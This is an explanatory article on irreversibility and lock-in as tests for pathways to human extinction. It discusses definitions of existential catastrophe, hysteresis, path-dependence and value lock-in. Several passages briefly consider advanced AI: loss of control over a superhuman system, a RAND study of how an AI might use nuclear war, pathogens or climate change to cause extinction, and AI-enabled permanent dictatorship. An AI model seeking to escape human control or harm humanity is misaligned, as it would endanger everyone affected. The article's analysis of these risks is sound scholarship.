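# Irreversibility and lock-in as criteria for identifying pathways to human extinction

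## Extinction, existential catastrophe and the idea of a pathway

Human extinction is the death of every member of the human species, with no successors that carry humanity on. Philosophers, climate scientists, biologists and computer scientists study what could cause it. They commonly compare dangers by how probable a disaster is and how much harm it would do. Some also ask whether anyone could still undo the process, using the concepts of irreversibility and lock-in. A change is irreversible if neither natural processes nor any means available to the people concerned will undo it within a stated time. Lock-in is a sharp, lasting narrowing of the range of probable futures, kept in place by self-reinforcing forces.

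Testing for irreversibility and lock-in can identify dangers that look mild today, but it can also mislead, because many irreversible changes kill no one. How well the test identifies pathways to extinction depends first on some definitions that writers on the subject often conflate.

### Global, existential, extinct

Global catastrophe is the loosest of the terms. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025), a survey of research on what could kill everyone, gives two thresholds for it. Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković suggested 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars of damage. The Global Challenges Foundation, which funds work on such risks, sets the threshold at a tenth of the world's population, or about 800 million people today. The 1918 influenza killed between 17.4 million and 100 million people, roughly 1 to 5% of those then alive, so it meets the first threshold but falls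 well short of the second.

Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, defined a much smaller class. He sorted risks by scope (personal, local or global) and by intensity. A disaster is "endurable" if people can recover from it or find ways of coping, and "terminal" if it annihilates its victims or cripples them irreversibly. A car theft is personal and endurable, for example, while a genocide that wipes out a people is local and terminal. Existential risks are the global terminal ones, in which an adverse outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". His 2013 revision changed the second half to "the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". The word "desirable" introduces a value judgement. ÓhÉigeartaigh reports the criticism that Bostrom's idea of a desirable future owes much to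 transhumanism, the project of remaking human beings by technology, which most people alive may not share.

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord shortened the definition of an existential catastrophe to "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". He includes cases where the destruction is nearly complete but a remote chance of recovery remains, and he deliberately leaves the threshold vague. *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes*, a guide to the terms by the research group Convergence Analysis, instead proposes the destruction of "the vast majority" of that potential. The philosopher Hilary Greaves has since analysed such definitions more closely.

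Bostrom's definition concerns intelligent life from Earth, and Ord's concerns humanity. The two give different results if the human species dies out and a descendant species or minds running on computers continue in its place. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) use "extinction" in the strict biological sense, meaning that no living *Homo sapiens* remain. They point out that anyone who counts successors as preserving humanity's prospects has to explain what makes those successors a continuation of humanity.

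Ord distinguishes three final outcomes by which aspect of the future is locked in. In extinction, no people remain; in an unrecoverable collapse, people remain but civilisation never returns; and in an unrecoverable dystopia, civilisation remains but is locked into a form with little or no value. Such a dystopia need not look terrible to the people living in it. Ord's examples, quoted by Convergence Analysis, include a world where people never notice some injustice and one where they irrevocably renounce further technology. Sienicki and Sienicki describe a related outcome, permanent disempowerment, in which people might be numerous and prosperous but have permanently lost both their influence over civilisation's course and any realistic means of regaining it.

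Extinction is the only kind of existential catastrophe that leaves no people alive. An argument that a process would lock in a collapse or a dystopia may justify calling the process an existential risk without giving any reason to think it would kill everyone.

### Permanence, severity and probability

In Bostrom's scheme permanence is part of the measure of intensity. It is better to treat it separately, as some simple arithmetic makes plain.

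Suppose a plague kills a third of a population and then ends. If the survivors' numbers grow by 0.5% a year, the population returns to its original size after about 81 years. Suppose instead that a lasting change makes each generation 2% smaller than the one before. After 81 years, or three generations, the population is only 6% smaller, but it keeps shrinking. It falls below half its original size after 35 generations, and a population of 8 billion would die out in about 1,100 generations, or 28,000 years.

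The plague is far worse for the people living through it, but only the slow decline ends in extinction. This assumes that the decline never stops, even though people would have every reason to stop it over a thousand generations. Permanence alone would not be enough to cause extinction either. An equally irreversible change could reduce the population by 2% once and leave the other 98% unaffected.

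The probability of an outcome is separate from how total or permanent it would be. Before the first test of an atomic bomb, some of those involved worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. The destruction would have been total and permanent, but ignition was physically impossible. Bostrom nonetheless counts the test as an existential risk at the time, because he defines risk by what people know when they have to decide. Convergence Analysis similarly distinguishes an existential risk, which is the chance of an existential catastrophe, from the catastrophe itself, and points out that writers who use the first term for the second confuse a statement about uncertainty with a statement about an event.

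Sorting disasters by permanence can produce harsh classifications. Bostrom classes a world war fought with conventional weapons as "endurable", along with a Nazi-style Reich that lasts a decade, and he calls the worst plagues and wars of the past "mere ripples" from the standpoint of humankind as a whole. *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, criticises this bar for existential catastrophe as "incredibly and unnecessarily high", since mass suffering across the planet can fail to reach it. Bostrom does say that an endurable disaster need not be acceptable or minor, which answers the objection if the scheme is used only to classify disasters. The objection has more force when the scheme is also used to set priorities, as in his maxipok rule of maximising the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe.

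### What could kill everyone

ÓhÉigeartaigh divides the candidate causes into those that are broadly independent of human activity and those that people produce or help along.

There is better data on natural causes. Flood basalts, which are huge outpourings of lava, seem to have played a large part in three of the five great mass extinctions, but they occur only once every 20 to 30 million years. Estimates of how often volcanoes erupt on the scale of Toba, 74,000 years ago, range from once every 60,000 years to once every 6 million, and volcanologists doubt that a single eruption could cause human extinction. Astronomers have tracked 95% of the asteroids more than a kilometre across, and Ord uses this to estimate a 1 in 120,000 chance of such an impact in the coming century. Exploding stars and gamma-ray bursts threaten the ozone layer once every 250 to 500 million years. Snyder-Beattie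 and colleagues calculate from how long the genus *Homo* has survived that all natural causes together carry a yearly extinction risk below 1 in 870,000, or less than about 1 in 8,700 per century. The risk researcher Seth Baum cautions that this calculation leaves out how a natural shock would interact with the fragile systems, such as power grids, that modern societies depend on and foragers did not.

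The human-made causes are more worrying and much harder to estimate:

- **Climate change and ecological damage.** Ord and the philosopher William MacAskill both consider the direct extinction risk from climate change very low, while Kemp and colleagues call the worst cases "dangerously unexplored". ÓhÉigeartaigh finds a direct link from pollution, soil loss and deforestation to full extinction implausible.
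- **Disease.** He knows of no credible work that sets out a plausible pathway from a natural pandemic to extinction as its main cause. For engineered agents opinions diverge widely. Millett and Snyder-Beattie judge the likelihood of extinction "extremely low"; Ord puts it at 1 in 30 for the century.
- **Nuclear war.** The main danger is a nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities dims the sun for years and crops fail.
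- **Artificial intelligence.** The scenario with the most direct link to extinction is loss of control over a system with superhuman abilities in planning and strategy. In one survey of 2,778 AI researchers, between 37.8% and 51.4%, depending on the wording of the question, gave at least a 10% chance to extinction or an equally bad outcome. Many research leaders think such outcomes highly unlikely.
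- **Physics experiments and technologies still to come.** The favoured theories put the risk from present particle experiments at zero. ÓhÉigeartaigh thinks that technologies nobody has yet developed are plausibly the greatest direct risk of all.

Several of these could also happen together, and a society weakened by one disaster would be less able to deal with the next. Even so, he thinks it would be very hard for a combination of them to cause total extinction.

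Ord estimates a one in six chance of existential catastrophe within the century, with AI alone accounting for one in ten. A 2008 survey of experts gave a 19% chance of extinction before 2100. These figures are not directly comparable, because Ord's includes collapse and dystopia while the survey's covers only extinction. Both are also subjective judgements. ÓhÉigeartaigh writes that such risks are hard to estimate because some events are so rare that they leave little evidence, some developments have no precedent, and some interactions are too complex to assign odds to. Bostrom argued in 2002 that trial and error is useless against a disaster that allows no second attempt, so people have to act on foresight.

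### Pathways

Foresight requires something more definite than a list of hazards. A pathway is a chain of causal steps from present conditions to a final outcome, and each step needs its own evidence.

In the proposed pathway from nuclear war to extinction, burning cities send soot into the upper atmosphere, harvests fail, famine follows, and the survivors of the famine then die. Scientists disagree about how much soot a war would produce. Xia and colleagues, whose work ÓhÉigeartaigh cites, estimate that a war between Russia and the United States could kill more than 5 billion people, whereas Reisner and colleagues expect less soot and milder effects. But even if the higher estimate is right, up to 3 billion people could remain alive, and the last step, from famine to the death of all survivors, still has no support. Better climate models would not fill this gap without an argument for why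 every remaining group, on every continent, would fail to feed itself.

Sienicki and Sienicki make this requirement general. In the sequence they set out for disasters that begin with AI, a hazardous process has real effects, the effects spread, intervention fails, a civilisation-wide catastrophe follows, and then preservation or recovery fails as well. Every arrow between these stages needs a separate argument. They also write the end of the chain as a piece of probability. Let *C* be a specified catastrophe, *E* an existential outcome, and *Q* the probability that humanity avoids every such outcome given that the catastrophe happens. Then

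P(*E*) = P(*C*) × (1 − *Q*) + P(*E* without *C*).

In a hypothetical case where the catastrophe has a 20% chance and *Q* is 99%, the first term is 0.2%. Doubling the chance of the catastrophe raises the term to 0.4%, but keeping the chance at 20% and lowering *Q* to 90% raises it to 2%. A modest error about survival and recovery can therefore matter more than a large error about the catastrophe itself, and there is the least evidence about survival and recovery. The last term of the formula covers routes without a great disaster, such as a gradual and permanent loss of human control. Omitting it amounts to assuming that it is zero, which needs an argument.

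Examining the final step separately can considerably change the assessment of a pathway. A team at RAND, an American research organisation, asked how an AI might use nuclear war, pathogens or climate change to cause human extinction, and did not count a global catastrophe or societal collapse as success. One team member reports in Scientific American that extinction would be very hard to achieve, but not impossible.

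A pathway is no more likely to be completed than its least likely necessary step. Preventing that step blocks the pathway, although another pathway may lead to the same outcome.

### Four rungs

Even when a pathway is real and its first steps are well documented, the outcome may still be distant or easy to avert. Four terms describe successive stages of the process, and the example of a man who drinks from a poisoned well can illustrate them.

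| Rung | Meaning | The man at the well |
|---|---|---|
| Underway | The process has started and is running, whether or not anyone can stop it. | He drinks the water every day. |
| Committed | The outcome will follow even if the cause stops now, unless somebody does more than stop the cause. | The poison in his body will kill him even if he drinks no more, but an antidote would save him. |
| Past the point of no return | No available action prevents the outcome. | No antidote will work any longer. |
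| Completed | The outcome has happened. | He is dead. |

Many disputes about extinction come from confusing a harmful trend with an unstoppable one, or either with extinction itself. A scientist might show that a harmful trend is underway, a journalist might report that it is unstoppable, and a critic might reply that humans have not gone extinct. All three may believe they are discussing the same claim.

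Technical terms can add to the confusion. Where effects are delayed, as with climate change, Ord, as quoted by Convergence Analysis, dates an existential catastrophe to the point of no return, so it may have already happened while everyone is still alive. Extinction happens only at the last stage. Sienicki and Sienicki observe that even the loss of humans' ability to reproduce would not yet be extinction, and that inferring extinction from it requires assumptions about biology and the survivors' remaining technology. They add that a low estimated chance of recovery does not prove a collapse irreversible. Ord's definition is more lenient because it allows for a remote chance of recovery, so writers can disagree about whether the same collapse is an existential catastrophe.

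The rung also depends on the outcome in question. The Sun is slowly growing brighter and will make the Earth uninhabitable for animals within several billion years. Nobody can prevent this with present means. But humanity has not necessarily passed a point of no return because, as ÓhÉigeartaigh notes, people may by then have adapted or spread beyond the Earth. Anyone who declares a point of no return is therefore forecasting what people will be able to do later, which is much harder to establish than that a process is underway.

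## What makes a change irreversible

Irreversibility, like a point of no return, usually depends on what people will later be able to do, but it can also depend on what they will be willing to do. Consider a valley that a government floods to make a reservoir. An orchid that grew nowhere else dies out, and no known process will bring it back. The woods could return, but somebody would have to drain the reservoir, remove the silt and wait a century or two for the trees to grow, and no government would pay for that. The river below the dam used to flood the meadows beside it every spring. Engineers could restore the floods at any time by opening the sluices, but they never do, because people have since built houses on the meadows.

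A change may thus be physically impossible to undo, too expensive to undo, or affordable to undo but left in place because nobody chooses to pay. Each claim needs its own kind of evidence. Biologists can judge the case of the orchid, and engineers and economists can estimate the cost of undoing the change to the woods. The claim that nobody will open the sluices is a political prediction, and one election could prove it wrong.

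Scientists often call a change irreversible without saying which sense they mean. Buhr, Lenzi and colleagues (2024), in *The concepts of irreversibility and reversibility in research on anthropogenic environmental changes*, examined 91 articles in which the terms were central to the argument and found that 74.7% gave no definition. Some writers use "irreversible" categorically, for an end such as extinction, and others use it relatively, for a change that lasts longer than some period people care about. The word can also express a decision that effects are "too costly to reverse", which may change with the budget even if the environmental conditions don't.

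In the stricter sense used in thermodynamics, practically every real process is irreversible. Someone can reheat cold coffee, but only by using fuel, so the world as a whole never returns to its earlier state. That sense is too broad to identify dangers, so a useful claim of irreversibility has to specify the thing to be restored, such as an orchid, a climate or a form of government.

A claim that a change is irreversible also has to specify whose ability to reverse it counts. A dictator could restore free elections at any time. If he never will, and his subjects cannot force him to, the loss of elections is irreversible for them but not for him.

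### The same change on different timescales

The *Glossary* of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, defines a disturbed state as irreversible on a given timescale if recovery by natural processes "takes substantially longer than the time scale of interest". The panel's previous assessment instead compared the recovery time with the time the system had taken to reach the disturbed state. For example, if an ice cap melts over 1,000 years and would regrow in another 1,000, the loss is irreversible on a timescale of one century under the newer definition, but not under the older one. The World's *The climate word of the day is 'irreversible'* (2014) reported that the panel, using the older definition, judged most aspects of climate change from carbon dioxide to be irreversible.

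Whether a rise in atmospheric carbon dioxide is irreversible depends on the period considered. The gas has a turnover time of only about 4 years because the atmosphere exchanges it with the oceans and plants, but much of it soon returns. The IPCC estimates that 15 to 40% of a single pulse of emissions stays in the air for more than 1,000 years and 10 to 25% for about 10,000, and that the remainder takes several hundred thousand years to disappear. The rise is therefore irreversible for a government that plans 50 years ahead, but natural processes reverse most of it over 10,000 years and all of it over a million.

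Physics does not determine what period to use when judging whether a change is irreversible. Buhr and colleagues cite two influential studies of climate thresholds that distinguish a "political time horizon" of less than a century from an "ethical time horizon" of 1,000 or 10,000 years. A writer who doesn't state a horizon still assumes one, but the reader can't check it.

The IPCC's definition counts only natural recovery, not deliberate repair. A change in the climate would still be irreversible under this definition even if people were undoing it with machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air. Anyone assessing threats to humanity also has to consider whether people could reverse a change, which makes irreversibility harder to establish.

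A reversible change can also have irreversible consequences. Melted ice may return over geological time, as Buhr and colleagues note, but species that die out in the meantime will not. Nuclear winter is likewise reversible on a timescale of a century, because the smoke would clear long before then, but if everyone starved in the meantime, the extinction would be permanent. Anyone who looked only for irreversible hazards would miss this pathway.

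### Hysteresis

Some systems stay changed even after people remove the cause. This is called hysteresis: the state of the system depends on its history as well as on present conditions. Bdolach, Kurths and Yanchuk (2025), in *Tipping in an adaptive climate network model*, use a simple equation for it to represent large parts of the climate, such as ice sheets, and other researchers have applied similar models to ecosystems. Written with *h* for the outside pressure, the equation is

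d*x*/d*t* = *x* − *x*³ + *h*.

Here *x* is the state of the system and d*x*/d*t* is the speed at which it changes. The system rests where the right-hand side is zero. With *h* = 0 this happens at *x* = −1, 0 and 1. The outer two are stable, because the system returns to them after a small push. The middle one is unstable, like a ball balanced on the ridge between two valleys.

Suppose the system starts in the lower state and *h* slowly rises. The lower resting point and the ridge move towards each other and meet at *x* = −1/√3, about −0.58, when *h* reaches √(4/27), about 0.385. Beyond that value, only the upper resting point remains, so the system jumps to it. When *h* falls again, the system stays at the upper resting point until *h* drops below about −0.385. That point then vanishes, and the system jumps back down. The table compares the resting states at the same pressure when *h* is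 rising and when it is falling.

| Pressure *h* | State while *h* rises | State while *h* falls |
|---|---|---|
| −0.4 | −1.16 | −1.16 |
| −0.3 | −1.13 | 0.79 |
| 0 | −1 | 1 |
| 0.3 | −0.79 | 1.13 |
| 0.4 | 1.16 | 1.16 |

Returning the pressure to zero therefore does not restore the old state. People would have to push about as hard in the opposite direction, which might be difficult but possible. But if *h* measures something that cannot fall below zero, such as the amount of a pollutant flowing into a lake, no available pressure would bring the lower state back. Buhr and colleagues report that some ecologists reserve "irreversible" for this stronger case, while other scientists apply it to any system that needs a larger push to recover than one would expect from its old threshold.

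After crossing the threshold, a system can still recover for a time. At *h* = 0.4, the system passes *x* = −0.58 at a speed of only 0.015 per unit of time. If *h* drops to 0 while *x* is still negative, the system returns to −1. Similarly, Bdolach and colleagues describe the loss of Greenland's ice as becoming irreversible if temperatures do not fall quickly enough after an overshoot.

Observers may not know where a real system's threshold lies. Rosier and colleagues, quoted by Buhr and colleagues, write that without prior knowledge of a system, one generally cannot tell whether it has tipped except by reversing the pressure and seeing whether the system returns. A failure to return is weak evidence at first, because the system may be returning slowly.

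### Permanence that nobody can observe

No comparable equation exists for a civilisation or a world government, but many definitions of existential catastrophe require a judgement about whether a loss would last. Greaves (2023) compares four approaches in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*.

The first defines the catastrophe as extinction. Greaves adds the word "premature", since humanity must end eventually, at the latest with the heat death of the universe. She also applies the definition to intelligent, sentient life that originated on Earth rather than to the human species. The definition is still too narrow for her purposes because it excludes unrecoverable collapse and dystopia, as well as a climate that permanently supports far fewer people.

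The second approach defines an existential catastrophe as any event that causes the loss of a large fraction of the value of humanity's future, judged by how things actually turn out. Even a trivial act can qualify. For example, someone could help a stranger across the road, and the delay could change which people are later born and lead to a permanent tyranny a century later. Greaves finds it a little strange to call the help an existential catastrophe, but sees no practical harm in doing so, because nobody could have predicted the result and so nobody would have reason to spend money on preventing it.

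Permanence is a greater difficulty. Suppose a totalitarian group uses AI to take over the world, and its rule looks almost certain to last forever. If there is a 5% chance that the regime soon falls, then on this definition there is a 5% chance that the takeover was not an existential catastrophe. Waiting would not settle the matter, because after 1,000 years an observer would know only that the regime had lasted 1,000 years. No human could ever confirm that it was permanent, since it might still fall as long as humanity survived. Any claim that a living society has suffered a permanent loss is therefore a prediction. The danger can still be assessed beforehand, and Greaves points out that preventing such a takeover would reduce existential risk on this definition too.

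Her third approach includes the prediction in the definition. An existential catastrophe is an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of the future's expected value, which is the average value of the possible futures, weighted by their probabilities. Greaves would accept 90% or 50% as a "large fraction". In one of her cases, a dictatorship will very probably last until humanity dies out, but there is about a 1% chance of overthrowing it. If a free future is worth 100, and both tyranny and extinction are worth 0, the takeover reduces the expected value from 100 to about 1. It therefore counts as an existential catastrophe as soon as it happens, even though it might be reversed. With a 40% chance of an early overthrow, the loss would be 60%, which meets the 50% threshold but not the 90% one.

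People can apply this definition while there are still decisions to make, but it means that an existential catastrophe need not be final. If the regime does fall, Greaves suggests describing the sequence as an existential catastrophe followed by an "existential eucatastrophe", a comparably large gain in expected value. The definition also does not require lasting harm. For example, a sadist might create an astronomical number of people, torture them for a few decades and then die, after which life returns to normal. Greaves's preferred definition excludes such cases by requiring a *permanent* loss of expected value. But this brings back part of the earlier difficulty, because if the regime falls, its damage was not permanent, unless permanence is itself a matter of probability.

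Expected value also depends on whose probabilities are used. Greaves imagines a dictatorship that advanced AI has made impossible to overthrow, though only its inner circle knows this. Everyone else reasonably hopes for liberation. If they discovered the truth, their estimate of the future's value would fall sharply. Under a definition based only on the effect of new evidence, the discovery would count as the catastrophe, even though the takeover had already done the damage. Greaves instead asks what the discovery would cause. Learning that the regime is permanent does not make it permanent, so the discovery no longer qualifies. She also considers using objective chances, which do not depend on what anyone knows, but this requires deciding whether the relevant chances are those of biology, psychology or some other science.

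Bostrom and Ord use the fourth approach, which defines the loss in terms of "potential". Greaves shows that which losses count depends on what potential means. If it is the value of the best future still possible, nothing destroys it, because even after human extinction a quantum fluctuation could in principle restore humanity. If it is what humanity could expect by acting as well as possible, many lasting tyrannies don't count as losses of potential, because people acting that well would end them. This reading misses losses that people could reverse but never will. Greaves concludes that potential is best understood as expected value, and that it is clearer to use that term.

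### How irreversible?

No change is absolutely irreversible if a quantum fluctuation counts as a way back. Changes can still differ in how much reversal costs, how likely it is and how long it takes. Computer scientists have measured these for the actions of software. *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions* (Canonaco, Pozanco and Borrajo, 2026) defines two standards for reversing an action within a budget *k*. Under the weak standard, every possible outcome has some way back that costs at most *k*. Under the strong standard, some plan guarantees a return for at most *k*, whatever happens along the way.

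Their example is a program that shops online. Each step costs 1, except returning a delivered item, which costs 10. To reverse an order, the program must get the item back into its basket. If the item has not shipped, the program can cancel the order, search again and add the item to the basket, for a total of 3. If the item has shipped, the program must return it instead of cancelling, which brings the total to 12. However, the item may become unavailable before the program adds it, and then the program must search again, perhaps many times. The order is therefore reversible for 12 on the weak standard, but no finite budget meets the strong one, even though the program will eventually succeed if each possible result of an action occurs sooner or later.

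The claim that humanity "could" recover from some disaster usually meets only the weak standard. It describes a possible way to recover but gives no upper limit on how often attempts might fail or how much would be lost when they did.

*Learning to Undo* (2025) describes a method that scores an action's reversibility from 0 to 1 by how often a program that takes the action returns to its starting state within *K* steps. Because the score depends only on how often the program returns, an action that it could easily undo but never does scores as low as one that it cannot undo.

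Irreversibility is a matter of degree, but it becomes a yes-or-no question once someone specifies the state to be restored, the deadline, the available means and the required probability of success.

### Three hard cases

A world dictatorship with a 1 in 10,000 chance of falling in any given year has a 99% chance of lasting a century, a 37% chance of lasting 10,000 years and a less than 0.005% chance of lasting 100,000 years. It is irreversible for anyone now alive, but it will almost certainly fall within 100,000 years.

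Whether an oppressive regime that eventually ends is an existential catastrophe depends on how long humanity would otherwise survive. Suppose the regime lasts exactly 10,000 years, those years are worth nothing and all free years are worth the same. The regime destroys 83% of the value of humanity's future if humanity has 12,000 years left, but only 1% if it has a million. In the second case it does not qualify on Greaves's thresholds, although the people living under it suffer just as much.

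If another species of ape evolved high intelligence and displaced humans, who then died out, the loss of *Homo sapiens* would be irreversible. Greaves argues that this extinction need not be an existential catastrophe from an impartial point of view if the newcomers are as intelligent and sentient as humans were.

**A species revived from stored cells.** Suppose a botanist froze some of the orchid's cells before the valley flooded. If someone learns to grow plants from them, an extinction that seemed physically impossible to undo becomes merely expensive to undo. Buhr and colleagues mention the claims made for "de-extinction" technologies as a sign that irreversibility can depend, at least in theory, on human motives and inventions. Whether the loss had been reversed would still depend largely on how it was described. The new plants would belong to the old species, but the plants that died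 would still be dead, and the valley would still be under water.

Frozen human cells would not make human extinction reversible in the same way. The orchid's cells are useful only because people can thaw them, and no people would be left after human extinction. Unless someone had left behind machines that could grow and raise children without human help, the cells would go unused and be lost when the power failed.

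## What lock-in means and how it arises

The loss of the orchid is irreversible, but it leaves most of the valley's possible futures open. Lock-in concerns how many futures remain probable and what keeps the others improbable. Economists took up the term in the 1980s to explain why people keep using a technology after the original reasons for choosing it no longer apply. Philosophers have since applied it to governments, moral values and the long-term future of civilisation.

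### The keyboard and the side of the road

The best-known case of lock-in is the QWERTY keyboard. In the early 1870s Christopher Sholes arranged the keys of his typewriter to stop its metal typebars from jamming. According to Paul David's *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985), the United States had little more than 5,000 such machines in 1880, and engineers were already finding ways to build typewriters without typebars. One rival layout had a middle row of ten letters that can spell over 70% of English words. Yet by 1905 the main makers of typewriters without typebars were offering QWERTY too.

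David gives three reasons why QWERTY became locked in. First, a typewriter was of little use to an office unless it had a typist who knew the layout. Second, as more offices bought QWERTY machines, more typists learned QWERTY, which gave other offices a reason to buy QWERTY machines too. Third, manufacturers adapted to the typists because they could rearrange the keys cheaply, while touch typists could not easily relearn. David calls such a sequence path-dependent because its outcome depends on early events, including accidents, that could have gone differently.

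The economist Brian Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, imagines an island where cars have just arrived and drivers may use either side of the road. Drivers use both at first, but if one side happens to get far enough ahead, everyone else joins it. A driver who then changes sides alone meets oncoming traffic, even if the other side would be safer for everyone. *QWERTY, Lock-In and Path Dependence* uses game theory to explain how staying put in this kind of problem can be a Nash equilibrium, in which nobody gains by changing course alone, and still be worse than everyone changing together.

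Arthur also built a mathematical model, which the Economic Journal published in 1989. Buyers choose between technologies A and B. Half of them prefer A, half prefer B, and they arrive in random order. In an example with invented numbers, each buyer gains 10 from the preferred technology or 5 from the other, plus 1 for every earlier buyer of the one they choose. At first all buyers follow their own taste, so A's lead rises or falls by one at random with each purchase. Once A is six buyers ahead, even people who prefer B gain more from A, so everyone buys A from then on. If buyers follow their own taste when both technologies offer the same gain, one technology gets six ahead after 36 buyers on average.

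The worse technology can win even when every buyer chooses sensibly. If each earlier buyer of B added 2 to its value instead of 1, B would be worth about twice as much as A after 100 sales. But if the first six buyers all happened to prefer A (a 1 in 64 chance), everyone after them would choose A too.

A government could still intervene, but the subsidy needed rises over time. In the original example, when A is six ahead, any subsidy above 1 makes B the better choice for the next buyer who already prefers B. When A is 100 ahead, the subsidy has to exceed 95.

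### Whether the keyboard does any harm

David thought that the market had settled on "the wrong system". He cited US Navy experiments from the 1940s with the keyboard August Dvorak patented in 1932. The Navy found that typists who switched to it became fast enough to repay the cost of retraining within ten days of full-time work. David argued that private employers still had little reason to pay for the training, because a typist could take the skill to another firm. But if the Navy's figure was right, an employer needed to keep the typist for only ten days to recover the cost. There is some reason to doubt the figure, since so few firms retrained their typists.

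The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis led the criticism, and Lewin (2001), in *The Market Process and the Economics of QWERTY*, surveys the two sides. Reason's *Typing Errors* (1996) explains that the sceptics accept that the past influences the future, since some things are durable, but not that markets get stuck with choices that no longer make sense. Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan later looked for this in laboratory markets and found no case of people staying with an inferior product. Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021) quotes their conclusion that theorists had imagined the danger and that real markets gave little sign of it. Laboratory markets are a limited test of David's case, though, because participants have not spent months learning a skill they would lose by switching.

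There is also good evidence that QWERTY suited the early machines, which could jam when two neighbouring typebars were struck in succession. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Galbraith and Kay (2025) report that typing a 145,000-word book by Mark Twain would do this 146 times with QWERTY and 2,358 times with Dvorak's layout. They conclude that QWERTY was neither an accident nor an inferior standard for its time. This counters the claim that the layout was bad from the start, but not the claim that people kept it after typebars had gone. In *Separating Myth from Probability*, Kay (2011) found strong support for the view that QWERTY was path-dependent.

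The keyboard is therefore a reasonable example of lock-in, but it is doubtful that this lock-in is harmful. Showing that a society is locked into something harmful also requires showing that the alternative would be better.

It is easier to argue that lock-in to fossil fuels is harmful. In *Understanding carbon lock-in*, Unruh (2000) argues that industrial economies are locked into them because technologies and institutions developed together and reinforced each other, forming what he calls a "Techno-Institutional Complex". For example, drivers buy petrol cars because there are petrol stations, and governments that depend on fuel taxes have a reason to keep both. Unruh (2002) argues that escape may need forces from outside the system, which implies that escape is possible.

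### A definition for the long term

Some features of society might matter a great deal to the fate of humanity if they lasted. In *The Precipice*, Ord uses "lock-in" to mean that key aspects of a civilisation's future become "almost impossible to change". Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman use a different definition in *AGI and Lock-in*, a 2022 report that the research group Forethought released in 2023. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human. Finnveden and his colleagues object that what is "impossible to change" depends on who might change it and what options they have, which is hard to specify if, for instance, someone has designed the beings in charge to dislike change.

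By their own definition, a feature of the world becomes locked in at a given time if there was notable uncertainty before then about how it would turn out in the long run, and much less afterwards, because far fewer possibilities still have a non-trivial probability. Human extinction is one of their examples. Another is many independent groups setting off to settle space in different directions, after which nobody can ever again coordinate them all.

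They are most concerned about "global value lock-in". Before it, powerful actors might come to hold many different values. Afterwards, they all hold values from a much smaller set, and it is very unlikely that any of them will adopt values from outside it. The lock-in must last at least millions of years, though not necessarily forever, and must substantially affect how good the future is.

A definition based on uncertainty has to specify whose uncertainty counts, which was also Greaves's problem with the secretly invincible dictatorship. Finnveden and his co-authors call an institution stable if an observer who had watched millions of similar civilisations would judge that it would probably last. Such an observer would still treat the weather, for example, as random. If the definition of lock-in uses the same kind of probability, a discovery about the world does not count as a lock-in.

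Finnveden and colleagues also admit that their definition treats a leader who rashly locks in his current opinions the same as a society that has thought carefully and is open to changing its mind, but probably won't.

### The urn

A game with coloured balls shows how the long-run outcome can become predictable while every step remains random. An urn starts with one red and one blue ball. A player repeatedly draws a ball at random and puts it back with another of the same colour. After two draws the urn contains one, two or three red balls out of four, each with probability 1/3. After any number of draws, all the possible mixtures are equally likely. Over many draws the share of red settles towards a fixed value, which at the start is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1.

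If the urn contains *n* balls and a share *p* of them are red, the final share of red will be *p* on average, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of

√(*p*(1 − *p*)/(*n* + 1)).

At the start this is about 0.29. With 70 red balls among 100, it is about 0.05, so the final share will probably be close to 0.70. The last column of the table shows the expected final share if someone adds ten blue balls.

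| Balls in the urn | Red balls | Expected final share of red | Standard deviation | Expected share after adding ten blue balls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.08 |
| 10 | 7 | 0.70 | 0.14 | 0.35 |
| 100 | 70 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.64 |
| 1,000 | 700 | 0.70 | 0.01 | 0.69 |

When 70 of the 100 balls are red, the next draw still has a 30% chance of being blue, but the chance that blue ends up with the larger share is less than 1 in 10,000. The share of red is locked in under the 2022 definition, although no single draw locked it in. The early draws mattered most. The first moved the expected share from 0.50 to either 0.67 or 0.33, whereas the next draw from 100 balls will move it by less than 0.01.

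David used this urn to describe how typists chose a keyboard layout, then turned to a stronger version in which one colour's share eventually approaches 100%. The simple urn can settle at any mixture of colours, so lock-in does not require one option to displace all the others.

### "Cannot escape" and "persists"

MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, considers the 2022 definition the best available and explains why two simpler ones fail. Under one of these, a society is locked in if it cannot escape its present state. This excludes a society whose rulers shape it and keep it that way indefinitely, because they could change their minds even though they won't. MacAskill regards such cases as central to what people mean by lock-in.

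The other is that a society is locked in if its state will very probably persist. *What is lock-in?* quotes a definition of this kind, and *Here Are The Pathways* applies the term to features that stay stable for centuries or longer, while describing this as a bit vague. It is hard to decide what counts as the same state. Imagine a society like today's without its worst flaws, which lasts for thousands of years while its people keep arguing, inventing and changing their laws. Its state persists if we describe it loosely enough, but few would call it locked in. A strict description can instead exclude a society that seems locked in, such as one that swings between boom and bust forever. That society never stays in one state, although it may have no other future.

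Looking only for persistence also misses events that decide what happens much later. MacAskill's example is whether the United States or China comes to dominate the world after someone builds an AI far more capable than people. Either country's government might change greatly over the following centuries, but the long-run future could still depend on which country came to dominate.

The 2022 definition covers such cases, but MacAskill points out that it makes lock-in no more than a large amount of predictable path-dependence. There is no sharp boundary, because nobody has specified how much uncertainty is "notable" or how much of a reduction is "significant". The term also confused readers of his drafts. He therefore prefers "persistent path-dependence", for effects that meet three conditions:

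- **Path-dependence.** The effect could easily have failed to occur if history had gone differently.
- **Persistence.** It can be expected to last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, assuming that this is long.
- **Predictable value.** It changes how good one should expect the future to be, even the very distant future.

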